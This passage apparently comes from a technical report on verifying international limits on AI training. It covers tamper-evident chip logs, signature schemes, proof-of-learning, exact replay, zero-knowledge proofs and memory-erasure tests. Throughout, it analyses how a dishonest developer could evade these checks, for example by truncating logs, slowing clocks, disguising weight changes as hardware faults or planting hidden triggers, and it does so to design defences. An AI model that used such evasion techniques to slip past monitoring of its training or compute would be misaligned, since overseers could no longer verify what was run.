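Truncation is a particular danger for random snapshots, because the Verifier doesn't know how many there should be. At 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, about 5,000 of the 100,000 chips will go 30 days without one by chance. A Prover could delete the latest entries of a few hundred other chips, and they would look the same. Petrie and Aarne suggest that accelerators could frequently send an "all OK" signal to show that nobody has tampered with them. If each signal also contained the counter and the latest hash, a shortened log would no longer match the signal.

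A counter inside the chip serves the same purpose where no signal can leave the building. It could be a row of tiny fuses, and the recorder would permanently burn one for each entry. Ten years of snapshots would need only about 365 fuses. If the log ends at entry 12 but 15 fuses are burned, an inspector knows that three entries are missing.

Auditors have to communicate to prevent a split view, because each log in it can be consistent and an auditor who sees only one will find nothing wrong. Crosby and Wallach require whoever submits an entry to pass the resulting signed root to auditors at once. The auditors then exchange roots and demand incremental proofs between those roots. At least one auditor must check each root. Publishing each root where everyone can read it also works. Kao proves a property called non-equivocation, but it means only that two different chains can't end in the same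 hash. A Prover can still show two chains that end in different hashes.

### After somebody steals the key

These protections are weaker if the Prover extracts a chip's signing key, since it can then sign any entries it likes. In 1997 Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed a property called forward integrity, under which a stolen key compromises only the entries made after the theft.

The simplest method changes the key every day. The chip hashes Monday's key to get Tuesday's, then erases Monday's. A thief who extracts the key on day 20 can compute the key for every later day, but can't reverse the hash to recover the keys for the first 19 days. Entries from those days stay protected against alteration, though the thief can still delete them.

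However, the Verifier needs the first key to check the entries, and could use it to compute all the others and forge evidence against the Prover. Rival states would need a version with public keys. Each day the chip would create a new pair of keys, sign the new public key with the old private key, and erase the old private key. Anyone could follow these signatures back to the public key the chip had when it left the factory, and nobody outside the chip would ever hold a private key.

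Forward integrity assumes that the recorder is honest until some moment of failure. Crosby and Wallach think it more realistic to distrust the log's keeper from the start. That fits a Prover, which has its chips from the day of delivery. Changing the keys still helps against a Prover that decides to cheat later or needs weeks to break into a chip. It matters most where the log stays in the building for a long time, because once the Verifier has received a root, the Prover can't use a stolen key to change the entries under it.

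### On the chip or on a server

Shavit's protocol allows either location, but a chip that uses a server stays frozen until the server acknowledges the hash.

Waiting for the server would make the cluster depend on it. If the server failed, about 417 of the 100,000 chips would freeze within an hour. A cluster answering users could tolerate losing 0.4 percent of its chips, but a training job that needed all of them would stop when the first one froze, after 8.6 seconds on average. A Verifier could halt a rival's training by switching off its own server, so a Prover is unlikely to accept the rule in this form.

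Using both locations works better than using either alone. The chip could write the entry to its own memory, resume work and send the entry later, which would avoid a round-trip delay for every snapshot. If a week passed without an acknowledgement, the chip would stop accepting new jobs. The Prover would gain a few days to attack the chip's memory before a copy left the building, but it would have to do so without leaving marks. Off-chip copies also survive when a chip burns out.

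The server should sign each acknowledgement and include the new root of its tree in it. The Prover can then keep the acknowledgements as receipts, in case the Verifier later removes an entry and accuses the Prover of never sending it.

An air-gapped site, with no electronic connection to the outside, could run the log server inside the building and release only one root a day. A root is 64 characters long in the usual notation, so a guard could read it over the telephone. Even if a sabotaged recorder replaced every root with stolen data, less than 12 KB a year would get out.

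The Prover at such a site might also slow the chip's clock, since it controls the chip's power and surroundings. In the earlier example, six hours of undeclared work were detectable because two log entries a day apart showed 4,320 fewer training steps than expected. If the clock had run a quarter slow, it would have recorded only 18 hours between those entries, and no steps would have appeared to be missing.

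The Verifier can check the time without trusting that clock. If an entry contains a number that nobody could have predicted before noon, and the server receives the entry's hash at 12:05, the recorder must have made the entry between those times. Public blockchains, which add unpredictable blocks of data at regular intervals, can supply the number. They can also supply the later limit because, as Petrie and Aarne point out, a hash in a blockchain must be at least as old as its block. Inspectors could bring fresh numbers to an air-gapped site on each visit, though the limits would then be as far apart as the visits.

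### The size of the log and of the preimages

Signatures take up most of the space in a snapshot log. Many signatures in use today are 64 bytes long, but one made with ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of an American standard designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, is 4,627 bytes.

| What somebody has to store | Per chip per year | Cluster of 100,000 per year |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot entries without signatures | 4.7 KB | 0.5 GB |
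| The same with 64-byte signatures | 7 KB | 0.7 GB |
| The same with ML-DSA-87 signatures | 174 KB | 17 GB |
| An entry for every five-second step, one ML-DSA-87 signature a day | 0.8 GB | 81 TB |
| Compressed kernel log | 107 GB | 10.7 PB |
| Preimages of the snapshots, 192 GB each | 7 TB | 700 PB |

Entries that stay on the chip don't need separate signatures, because the chip can sign the latest hash when an inspector reads the log. A year of snapshot entries would then take less than 5 KB of the chip's protected memory. If the recorder signed every step separately, the log in the fourth row would grow from 0.8 GB to 30 GB per chip, so frequent logs should combine many entries under one signed root. Kernel logs are too large for protected memory, so the Prover can keep them on ordinary drives, as it does the preimages, while the recorder logs only their roots.

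Each preimage is about 40 million times as large as its entry, even with the long signature. The Verifier can keep every entry permanently, but an agreement must set when the Prover may delete the preimages. At the hard-drive price used earlier, the drives to store a full year of preimages would cost €12.5 million, compared with €1 million for 30 days.

### What the hashes reveal

A hash doesn't reveal the weights, but comparing many hashes can reveal other information. If 3,000 chips log the same weight hash, they are probably serving the same model. If all 3,000 hashes change on the same night, the Prover has probably released a new version. A Verifier could also hash every openly published model and look for matches.

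To hide these patterns, the recorder can hash the weights as usual and then hash the result together with a secret random number, called a salt:

logged value = H( salt ‖ H(weights) )

A fresh salt for each entry makes identical models produce different log values. At an audit, the Prover reveals the salt for the chosen entry, and the Verifier repeats the second step with the approved model's hash. The comparison then works as before and doesn't expose the weights or the other entries. The Prover has to store each salt as carefully as the preimage, because it needs both to answer a challenge.

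Hashing alone doesn't hide small, guessable pieces of data, such as a short user request. In the earlier example with four letters, proving that the third block held "c" meant revealing the hash of "d", which the Verifier could have identified by trying every letter of the alphabet. Each block needs its own salt, because a single salt added at the root wouldn't prevent this. The recorder can derive all the salts by hashing one secret seed with each block's number, so it only has to store the seed. Kao's basic construction hashes its fields without a salt, so anyone using it for guessable data would have to add salts.

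Petrie and Aarne suggest two ways to protect the more detailed contents of a log. Regulators could receive them after a fixed delay, when the secrets in them are less valuable. Or the developer could keep them unless an incident requires opening them, as with an aircraft's black box. In both cases the Verifier should receive the hashes immediately, because otherwise the Prover could rewrite the log before handing it over.

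Both options delay detection. With a six-month delay, a forbidden 30-day run could produce a model that the Prover uses for half a year before anyone examines the evidence. A black box does little to enforce a limit on training compute, because breaking the limit causes no visible incident. It is more useful for questions such as which model controlled a system when something went wrong. The Prover would also have to keep the preimages for as long as someone might need them to investigate an incident.

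Giving the Verifier encrypted copies in advance would be risky. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) warns that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt once they are able to. It is safer for the Prover to keep the data and give the Verifier only salted hashes.

### Signatures that must outlast the chip

A recorder built into an accelerator in 2027 may still be signing entries in the 2030s. If somebody found a way to compute its private key from its public key, the Prover could forge entries without opening the chip, so inspectors would find no broken seal. The Verifier could forge entries against the Prover just as easily.

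If the signature check on the chip's firmware failed in the same way, the Prover could install a recorder that always logged a harmless model. The manufacturer might be unable to fix the check with an update, because the chip would use the same broken method to verify the update.

This became more urgent on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at each company had found mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that now secure the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies didn't name the algorithms. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the post-quantum standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which rely on different mathematics. Both companies moved up their own switch to these standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

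Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of national security systems to speed up the same move. It gave priority to firmware signatures and keys built into hardware, which can be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. Eight companies, including Google and Amazon, which design their own accelerators, supported the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

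NIST published two post-quantum signature standards in 2024. ML-DSA is based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, and since the log already depends on one, it adds no new mathematical assumption. SLH-DSA signatures are longer, at 7,856 to 49,856 bytes, but even the longest would take up only 1.8 MB per chip per year at the snapshot rate. A recorder could therefore sign each snapshot with both schemes, so that a forger would have to break both.

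A post-quantum design can still be insecure. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with one of the company's models, that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that was not in production use. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that the real measure of readiness is the ability to change algorithms. A recorder therefore needs spare memory and processing power for longer keys, and a second way to authenticate updates if the first one fails.

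While the old signature scheme is still secure, a chip can create a new key and sign it with the old one. Once the scheme is broken, anyone could forge that signature, so inspectors would have to register the new keys in person. At Shavit's assumed pace of 1,000 chips a year per inspector, registering the example cluster's keys would take 100 inspectors one year.

Old entries can stay protected after the signature scheme is broken if the Verifier received their root beforehand. A forger who could sign anything in 2035 would still have to break the hash function to fit a false entry into a tree whose root the Verifier had held since 2027. Entries whose root never left the Prover's building would lose their protection once the signature scheme was broken.

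## Checking a logged hash against the declared computation

A preimage that matches a logged hash shows what one chip held at one moment, but not how the bytes got there. Suppose an agreement bars developers from training on code for exploiting security holes. A Prover that breaks this rule can hand over the real weights and a false transcript that lists only harmless data. The hash will match because the weights are real. To detect this, the Verifier has to check whether the declared data, settings and starting point would have produced those weights.

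Shavit gives several reasons why the most obvious check, repeating the whole training run, won't work. The Verifier would need as much computing power as all the runs it checked, and the Prover would have to reveal its data and model. Tiny differences between machines would also make the repeated run diverge from the original. A Prover might also find a false transcript that does lead to the recorded weights. In the simplest case, the Prover would claim that the snapshot shows the random weights set before training began.

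### Proof-of-learning

In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, a check that takes less computation but was designed for a different dispute, over who trained a model. If someone steals a model and claims to have trained it, the real developer can show the intermediate stages of training, which the thief never had.

1. During training, the Prover saves a checkpoint every *k* steps, along with the data order and settings. A checkpoint contains the weights and, with most modern optimizers, the optimizer state.
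2. The Verifier checks that the first checkpoint looks random.
3. It picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints.
4. For each pair, it loads the earlier checkpoint and trains for *k* steps on the recorded data.
5. It compares its result, W′, with the recorded later checkpoint, W, and accepts the pair if the distance ‖W − W′‖ is below a small limit ε.

The distance between two sets of weights is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. If a two-weight model should have reached (0.50, 0.20) and the replay gives (0.51, 0.20), the distance is 0.01. The limit on this distance must be large enough to allow for the small differences between machines.

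A run of 100,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000 has 100 segments. Replaying five of them takes 5 percent of the compute used in the original training. If ten segments are false, replaying five at random has a 42 percent chance of including at least one of them. Researchers have since published several ways to make the original scheme accept false transcripts.

### Proof-of-training-transcript

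Shavit's problem is harder than catching a model thief, who has only the finished model and wants to spend less than the real developer did. A Prover that broke the rules has the whole true transcript, and might be willing to pay for the training a second time to produce a convincing forgery.

Shavit calls the stricter requirement proof-of-training-transcript. A good protocol accepts true transcripts with high probability and takes the Verifier at most time J. Anyone who spends less than a much longer time, F, computing a false transcript should have only a small chance of getting it accepted. A transcript counts as false only if its data or settings differ substantially from the real ones, so leaving out a few documents wouldn't make it false. In 2023 no protocol met this definition, and Shavit left finding one as an open problem.

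Some rules on how training is done would make forgery harder. Without them, a Prover could report one long run as four short ones, each starting from the weights where the previous one stopped. A run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations would then look like four runs of 4 × 10²⁴, all below the European threshold. Shavit would require every run to start from weights that a standard random-number generator produces from a short seed. The Verifier can run the generator with the same seed and check that the starting weights match.

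The Prover could also commit to its settings and data batches before training begins, by having a chip log their hash. At that point the Prover can't know when the chip will take a snapshot or which weights the snapshot will contain, so it can't work backwards from the snapshot to a suitable false transcript. This doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own training data during training.

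The Verifier has the advantage of moving last. The Prover has to submit its transcript without knowing which tests the Verifier will run, and the Verifier can keep a collection of secret tests. Shavit compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which doesn't disclose all its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

A snapshot from one chip contains only one weight shard, so the Prover has to account for that shard but could invent the rest of the model around it. Shavit thinks, but does not prove, that this would be about as hard as forging a complete transcript. The invented layers would need a believable training history, and at every step they would have to send the real shard exactly the inputs and gradients that produced its recorded changes. Freezing chips in groups of 1,000, as in the earlier compromise, would leave the Prover much less room to invent, because the snapshots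 would record many shards at the same training step.

### Testing what the model remembers

Replaying a few segments leaves most of a transcript unchecked. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud looked for tests cheap enough to run on every segment. They used the fact that a model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it hasn't seen. For a passage *d* and a checkpoint W, they defined

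M(d, W) = average loss on held-back text − loss on d

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. If the loss is 3.0 on held-back text and 2.8 on the passage, the score is 0.2. The score should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the passage, and then fade.

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint after every 1,000 of its 18,000 steps. On average, each segment's score was highest at the checkpoint right after it. They found the same pattern in published Pythia models with up to a billion weights, and it was clearer in the larger ones. A sample of 1 percent of the data was enough. They estimate that their new tests use 1.3 percent as much compute as the original training, assuming that running a model on some text takes a third as much compute as training on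 it. Replaying suspicious segments takes additional compute.

They also tied the order of the data to its content. The Prover hashes every item in the dataset, adds a short random number *r*, and hashes the result:

seed = H( H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r )

The seed determines both the starting weights and the order in which the model sees the data. Changing one letter in one document would change the seed and so shuffle the whole dataset differently. The Prover also can't design a batch that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, because it doesn't know where in the run that batch will fall.

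The table shows how the tests handled several kinds of false transcript.

| What the Prover does | Result |
|---|---|
| Joins the start of one run to the end of another, to hide the data used in between | Caught: the weights jump, and the model has no memory of the earlier segments |
| Fills that jump with invented checkpoints | Caught: the invented checkpoints show no memory of the declared data |
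| Skips 5, 50 or 95 percent of the declared data in a segment | Flagged for replay, since the estimated maximum share skipped rises with the true share |
| Adds 50 percent more web text, or 5 percent computer code, to a segment | Missed by the memory test, but the weights move further than expected |
| Adds a modest amount of data to a few segments | Missed |
| Makes small changes to the weights, for example to plant a hidden trigger | Missed |

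The estimate for skipped data compares the declared passages with the held-back ones. The tenth of held-back passages whose scores rose least during a segment sets a cutoff. If the model had trained on all the declared passages, few of them would fall below that cutoff. If 3 percent do, the Prover can have skipped at most 3/10, or 30 percent, of the declared data.

What these tests miss matters more than what they catch when the rule is against forbidden data. The Verifier can't test whether a model remembers a document that the Verifier has never seen, so it can detect secretly added data only through unexpected changes in the weights. Choi and colleagues suspect that a Prover might hide those changes by using a lower learning rate (which scales each weight change) than it reported. The memory effect also weakens near the end of training, and the seed method doesn't cover reinforcement learning.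 These tests therefore work best for choosing which segments to replay.

### Why an honest replay can fail a hash check

Replay is complicated because the same calculation does not always give the same bits. Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, on a computer that keeps three digits, starting with 100 and adding 0.4 twice gives 100, because 100.4 rounds back to 100 each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

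*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example in the formats that accelerators use. In it, a computer adds 10.02, 13.1628132 and 0.2 in FP32, a four-byte format, and then rounds the total to the two-byte FP16.

| Order | Total in FP32 | Rounded to FP16 | Last four bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10.02 + 13.1628132) + 0.2 | 23.3828144 | 23.390625 | 1001 |
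| (10.02 + 0.2) + 13.1628132 | 23.3828125 | 23.375 | 1000 |

The two results differ only in the last bit, but their ordinary hashes look unrelated. In the earlier four-letter example, b and c also differ only in their last bit when stored as text, but their hashes begin with 3e23 and 2e7d. A Verifier comparing hashes therefore can't distinguish an honest replay with one different bit from a replay of another model.

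GPUs divide long sums among thousands of threads, and different GPU types divide them differently. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models with the same data order and seed on three types of NVIDIA GPU. The weights diverged steadily during training, even with the software's deterministic options switched on.

According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), inference software is deterministic under fixed settings, which is why Cankaya and colleagues would have the Prover log those settings. Exact replay would be hopeless if inference varied mainly because parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order, but that isn't the main problem. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes this explanation as a common belief.

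### Reproducing every bit

Training is harder to repeat exactly than inference, because the chips constantly combine their gradients. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) report that forcing a fixed order of operations slowed the training of a seven-billion-weight Llama model on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2 percent. Most of the delay came from computing the gradients of attention, which takes 23 to 82 percent longer in deterministic mode, depending on the length of the text. Splitting individual layers between chips causes a bigger problem, because the available deterministic settings reduce the chips' communication bandwidth by 64 to 89 percent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose new software to avoid this loss.

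The Verifier may not have the same GPUs as the Prover, or may not trust them. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) show how to reproduce a GPU's matrix multiplications on a CPU. They ran test calculations on NVIDIA GPUs to find out in which direction the chips round, how they treat extremely small numbers, and in what order they add. A CPU following the same rules reproduced every tested product exactly, for three generations of GPU and three number formats. The Prover doesn't have to change how it trains.

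The tests covered the H100's generation but not the generation of the B200s in the example cluster. The Verifier would also need another way to reproduce the operations in attention and optimizer updates that aren't matrix products. Because an ordinary processor is much slower than a GPU, the method suits small samples, such as the tiles described earlier.

Another option is to avoid rounding differences by using only integers, which give the same total when added in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes an inference program that does this. A language model running on it gave outputs with the same hash on ARM and x86-64 processors. However, the Prover would have to run its models with integer arithmetic, and the published tests cover inference, not training.

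### Logging how the Prover rounded

Srivastava and colleagues let the two machines' results differ slightly and then correct the differences. The Prover trains in a more precise format than the final model needs and rounds the results to the less precise format after each layer, which removes most of the differences.

Rounding fails when a result lies close to a boundary. If the Prover's GPU computes 2.4999 and the auditor's computes 2.5001, rounding to the nearest whole number gives 2 and 3. The Prover therefore logs that it rounded down, and the auditor also rounds down and gets 2. Away from a boundary, copying the Prover's rounding direction could create a mismatch. If the Prover computes 2.0001 and rounds down to 2, an auditor who computes 1.9999 and rounds down gets 1. For such results, the log contains an instruction to ignore the Prover's rounding direction.

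This gave identical weights on every pairing of the three GPU types, for both an image model with 23 million weights and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

If correct replays produce identical weights, the Prover and Verifier can settle a dispute by binary search. Each builds a Merkle tree over the hashes of its checkpoints, and they compare roots. If the roots differ, they compare the two branches below and follow the first one that doesn't match. With 1,024 checkpoints, ten of these steps find two neighbouring checkpoints where the earlier one matches and the later one doesn't. A judge then needs to repeat only the training between those two. This also protects the Prover, because a hostile Verifier that claims the replay failed has to identify where, and anyone with access to the data can check the claim.

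The size of the logs is the main obstacle to using this method on large models. For GPT-2, each step on 512 tokens produced about 92 million rounding decisions, which took up 20 MB after compression. The auditor needed only about 21 of them. At the same rate per token, a run on ten trillion tokens would produce 390 PB of logs, which would fill about €7 million of hard drives. Larger models also produce more results per token. If that number grows in proportion to layers times width, Llama 3.1 405B would need about 220 times as much storage, costing about €1.6 billion. Srivastava and colleagues hope to predict which decisions matter, which would remove nearly all of this data.

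The log also gives a dishonest Prover some choice over the final model. If the Prover knows which GPU the auditor will use, it can find the results where the auditor will follow the log, and round each one whichever way it prefers. With *n* such results, it can choose among 2ⁿ slightly different models. All of them still come from the declared data and settings, and Srivastava and colleagues found that hardware differences changed a model much less than shuffling its data did. They don't establish what a determined Prover could achieve this way.

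### Accepting results that are close enough

Rounding differences can change the hash of a recomputed result, so AFTUNE, by Jin and colleagues, uses two separate checks. When a TEE audits part of a training run, it first confirms that the stored inputs and outputs match the cloud company's hashes exactly. It then repeats the calculation and compares its result with the stored output, allowing for rounding.

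The TEE can't hold a large model, and training inside it is very slow, with a small vision model taking 31 times as long. AFTUNE therefore divides a run into blocks, each covering a few layers over a few steps. For Llama-3.1-8B, the TEE took 48 seconds to replay a block of four layers and eight steps. The whole run on 2,048 examples took 76 seconds on GPUs with AFTUNE's recording on, so checking every block would be slow. But different blocks can be checked on different machines at the same time, because each needs only its own stored inputs and outputs.

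The number of blocks the customer has to check depends on the kind of cheating. Checking 5 percent of them had a 99 percent chance of exposing a company that skipped half the training steps. If the company had instead replaced 10 percent of the data, checking 20 percent of the blocks caught it only 36 percent of the time. Concentrating on the blocks where data enters the model raised this to 98 percent with half as many checks. If the company had changed 10 percent of the weights at a single step, checking half of all the blocks had a 50 percent chance of detecting the change.

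The tolerance is safe only if harmful changes are larger than honest rounding errors. In training, changing a model's behaviour by tampering with its weights took changes far larger than these errors, even in BF16. But at inference, Jin and colleagues found that small changes to the intermediate results could alter the model's answer while staying within the normal error for BF16. In FP32 the errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and the same attacks stood out clearly. Jin and colleagues therefore treat FP32 as the minimum for checking inference. Many operators use BF16 because it halves the size of the data, so switching to FP32 would double it.

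| Method | Tested on | Main cost | What the Prover can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay on the same type of GPU | Llama 7B on eight H100s | Training 1.6–8.2% slower | Nothing in a replayed segment |
| Exact replay on an ordinary processor | Matrix products from three GPU generations | Slow replay | Operations other than matrix products |
| Integer arithmetic | Inference | The model has to run in integers | Nothing in a replayed calculation |
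| Logged rounding | GPT-2 and an image model | Training 20–40% slower, plus very large logs | Rounding near boundaries |
| Tolerance | Models with up to 14 billion weights | Training 11–36% slower for the two language models | Anything smaller than the tolerance |

Exact replay is worth the trouble between rival states because a tolerance always permits some deviation from the declared computation. The earlier estimate that a large cluster could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days depended on such deviations. Tolerances are more suitable between a customer and a cloud company, where the customer mainly fears a worse or sabotaged model.

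### A cluster that both sides accept

The Prover won't give its weights and data to the Verifier, so the Verifier can't run the replay itself. Shavit proposes using a neutral cluster with no permanent storage, which would work much like the isolated facility in Cankaya's design, which releases only the verdict. A third party could run the cluster, or the two sides could supervise it together. After checking the Prover's data against the hashes, the cluster repeats a segment of the declared run and compares the relevant slice of the result with the weight shard from the snapshot. It can then test whether the declared run followed the rules, for example by searching a random sample of the training data for forbidden material.

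The size of this cluster depends on how often the Prover saves checkpoints. Suppose all 100,000 chips of the example cluster work on one job with five-second steps, and the Prover saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. A random snapshot falls on average 500 steps after the last checkpoint. The full cluster takes 42 minutes to run 500 steps, so a neutral cluster with 1,000 of the same chips would need 69 hours to check one snapshot. The earlier inspection example yielded 187 hashes a month. If they all came from a job of this size, checking one month's hashes would take about 18 months.

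A region log with a hash for every step would make this check much shorter. The Prover could recompute the state just before the snapshot on its own chips and show that it matches the log. The neutral cluster would then have to repeat only one step per snapshot, which takes about eight minutes, or 26 hours for all 187. The Verifier could test the rest of the run by choosing other steps at random. This works only if the replay is exact, because the recomputed state has to match a hash.

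Keeping the neutral cluster compatible with the training chips may be difficult. Shavit suggests building one cluster for each type of chip, which both sides would have to trust and keep up to date. The Verifier could also ask the Prover for extra checkpoints between two existing ones, with steadily falling loss. Perhaps only a Prover with the real transcript could produce them. The Prover would do the heavy computing in its own data centre, so the neutral cluster would only have to check the results, without doing any training.

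### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could make the neutral cluster unnecessary. It lets the Prover show that a calculation on secret data gave a particular result, without revealing the data. The Verifier can check the proof on an ordinary computer and doesn't have to trust the machine that made it.

Such proofs have required far too much computing to be practical for large training runs. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step of a ten-million-weight image model on 16 images. Baker and colleagues estimated that proving a whole run would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the training itself. The usual proof systems also work with whole numbers, so they prove a converted version of the calculation, not the one the GPU performed.

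Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can bring the overhead for training down to between 2 and 10 percent. Their design relies on three kinds of evidence, which they call anchors:

- Before training, the Prover publishes a hash that covers the model's design, its starting weights and the dataset.
- During training, network taps hash the traffic between servers.
- Also during training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step.

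The Verifier later picks a step, and the Prover repeats it on its GPUs. The proof covers only a random sample of the resulting numbers and shows that they match the published hashes and that the GPU calculated them correctly, with the same rounding. With 4,605 numbers sampled from each matrix product, the chance of missing an error that affects 1 percent of the product is about one in 10²⁰, but an error that affects one number in 10,000 would be missed 63 percent of the time.

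To enforce a limit on training compute, the Prover can also include a running total of operations in each proof. If the total exceeds the declared limit, the Prover can't produce a valid proof for the next step. The Verifier would learn that the run stayed within the limit without learning the model's design.

Nearly all of the estimated overhead comes from making the training deterministic. Hashing adds 0.5 to 1.5 percent. Storing the weights of a 405-billion-weight model at 100 successive steps takes 81 TB. Repeating an optimizer update also requires the optimizer state, which would raise the total to about 570 TB with the common training recipe that uses sixteen bytes per weight. Drives for that much data would cost only about €10,000.

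Generating the proofs takes additional computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a proof for one step of that model would have to satisfy 2.6 × 10¹³ elementary equations, and that 1,024 GPUs could handle about a billion per second. At that rate, one step would take about seven hours, and the same GPUs could prove about 100 steps in a month. If 1 percent of the steps in the run were false, trying to prove 100 randomly chosen steps would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one false step.

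In June 2026, a working demonstration was expected to take about 36 months, with thirteen listed problems to solve first. The riskiest is proving that the gradient was calculated correctly. Nobody has produced such a proof for a complete language model in the GPU's own number formats, even for a model with only a million weights. If it can't be done, the protocol will have to be redesigned. The taps can't observe traffic between GPUs in the same server. It is also unclear how to match the bytes on a cable to the numbers in a calculation, because the communication software doesn't use a fixed format.

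The design doesn't yet cover training across several data centres, reinforcement learning, or mixture-of-experts models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that frontier developers increasingly rely on the last two. They targeted ordinary pre-training first because it is the simplest case and every later version of a model builds on it.

### When the replay doesn't match

A failed replay, like any other failed check, may have an innocent cause. Exact replay makes the cause much easier to find.

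| Cause | What happens when they repeat the check | Where the difference starts |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the checking computer | It disappears on another machine | Anywhere |
| Software fault or wrong setting | It returns until somebody corrects the software or setting | In the same operation, across many records |
| Hardware fault during the original run | It returns every time | In one or a few numbers on one chip |
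| False transcript | It returns every time | In a batch of data or a checkpoint, usually affecting many numbers |

Srivastava and colleagues found that a standard PyTorch function for generating random numbers gave different results for long inputs, even with the same seed, and they had to write their own version. The tests that Cankaya wants before a system goes into use could find such subtle software faults if the Prover trained a harmless model and the Verifier replayed the training.

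A hardware fault in the original run is the hardest innocent cause of a mismatch to recognise. A wrong number enters the weights, the recorder hashes them correctly, and training continues from there. Every correct replay will then fail to match the record. Keeping extra copies of the data doesn't help, because all the copies contain the error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the rate of these silent errors at one per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, the example cluster would have 24 to 240 a day.

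Silent errors are frequent enough to disrupt an audit. A large run of ten million GPU-hours would contain 100 to 1,000 of them. If the run had a million steps, up to one step in 1,000 would fail an exact replay even though the Prover was honest. In the earlier calculation, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 reduced the chance of catching a dishonest Prover from 96 to 20 percent.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that nobody can tell a single silent error from a deliberate change, and that a sophisticated Prover could disguise its changes as errors. They call for statistical tests, which would first need better data on how current chips fail. Random faults should follow known patterns, such as repeated errors from one defective part. A Prover would have to make its deliberate changes imitate those patterns and still achieve something useful.

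An agreement could also limit what the Prover gains by blaming hardware faults. If the Prover could dismiss any failed step as a fault, it could train on forbidden data for 1,000 steps in every million. It should therefore have to locate the fault. Binary search finds the step, and hashes of each layer's results narrow it down to one operation. The Prover would then show that changing only a few numbers in that operation makes the replay match the recorded result. A batch of forbidden data couldn't pass this test because it changes nearly every weight a little. The agreement could also cap the number of excused faults and let the Verifier remove the responsible chip to examine it.

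The Prover has its own reasons to look for these faults. A defective GPU may pass general tests and fail only on particular training work, so engineers often have to replay the original job to find it. A Prover that regularly replays randomly chosen steps could catch many silent errors within hours, return to the last good checkpoint, and log the correction before any inspector asks.

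## Showing that nothing undeclared was in memory

A Prover can pass every replay and still run undeclared work, for example by loading a forbidden model from host memory between snapshots. Showing that the declarations leave nothing out is called the completeness problem.

A log of HBM doesn't cover host memory, disks or the memory inside network switches, and at 0.1 snapshots a day it leaves a chip's own HBM unchecked for ten days at a time on average. NVIDIA builds its 72-GPU Blackwell racks from GB200 trays, each with four GPUs and two host processors. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* puts the disk space of a GB200 system at 15 TB, enough for fifteen copies of a one-terabyte model.

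Hidden data can do harm even if network taps like those of Cankaya and colleagues hash everything that crosses the data centre's boundary. A hidden model can be useful inside the building, for example by writing training data for a declared one, and the boundary may leak. At the 40 megabits a second estimated earlier for a large cluster, about 430 GB could leak in a day. If the Verifier could make the Prover erase all its memory every day, a one-terabyte model would be erased before half of it had leaked.

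### Filling the memory with random numbers

A proof of secure erasure lets the Verifier check that the Prover has erased its memory without having to trust the Prover's claims or the hardware. The Verifier has the Prover fill the whole memory with random numbers, then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations. Random numbers can't be compressed, so a Prover that can return all of them has no room for anything else.

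Suppose a memory has four blocks and the Verifier sends the numbers 7, 2, 9 and 4. A cheating Prover keeps a piece of its old data in the third block and stores only 7, 2 and 4. Each random question has a one in four chance of asking about the missing 9, so the Prover's chance of answering ten questions correctly is only 5.6 percent.

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) traces the method to a 2010 protocol by Perito and Tsudik for clearing malware from small, cheap devices. The method replaces the data but isn't meant to stop a laboratory from recovering faint traces of it.

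Sending the numbers is simple but requires a lot of traffic. Amodo Design calculates that sending 500 TB, its figure for a rack, would take two to three hours over one 400-gigabit link. Filling the example chip's HBM over its own network link would take only 3.84 seconds, but the Verifier would have to supply 5 PB/s to fill the whole cluster at that speed. Every chip also needs different numbers, because otherwise one chip could answer for the others.

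The alternative is to send a short seed and have each device compute the numbers from it. The Prover could then cheat by discarding the numbers, keeping its hidden model, and recomputing whichever number the Verifier asks for.

### Making a discarded number slow to rebuild

The defence is a time limit. If a cheater can compute at most *q* hashes before its answer is due, and needs at least γ hashes to rebuild a number it has discarded, the test works when

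q < γ

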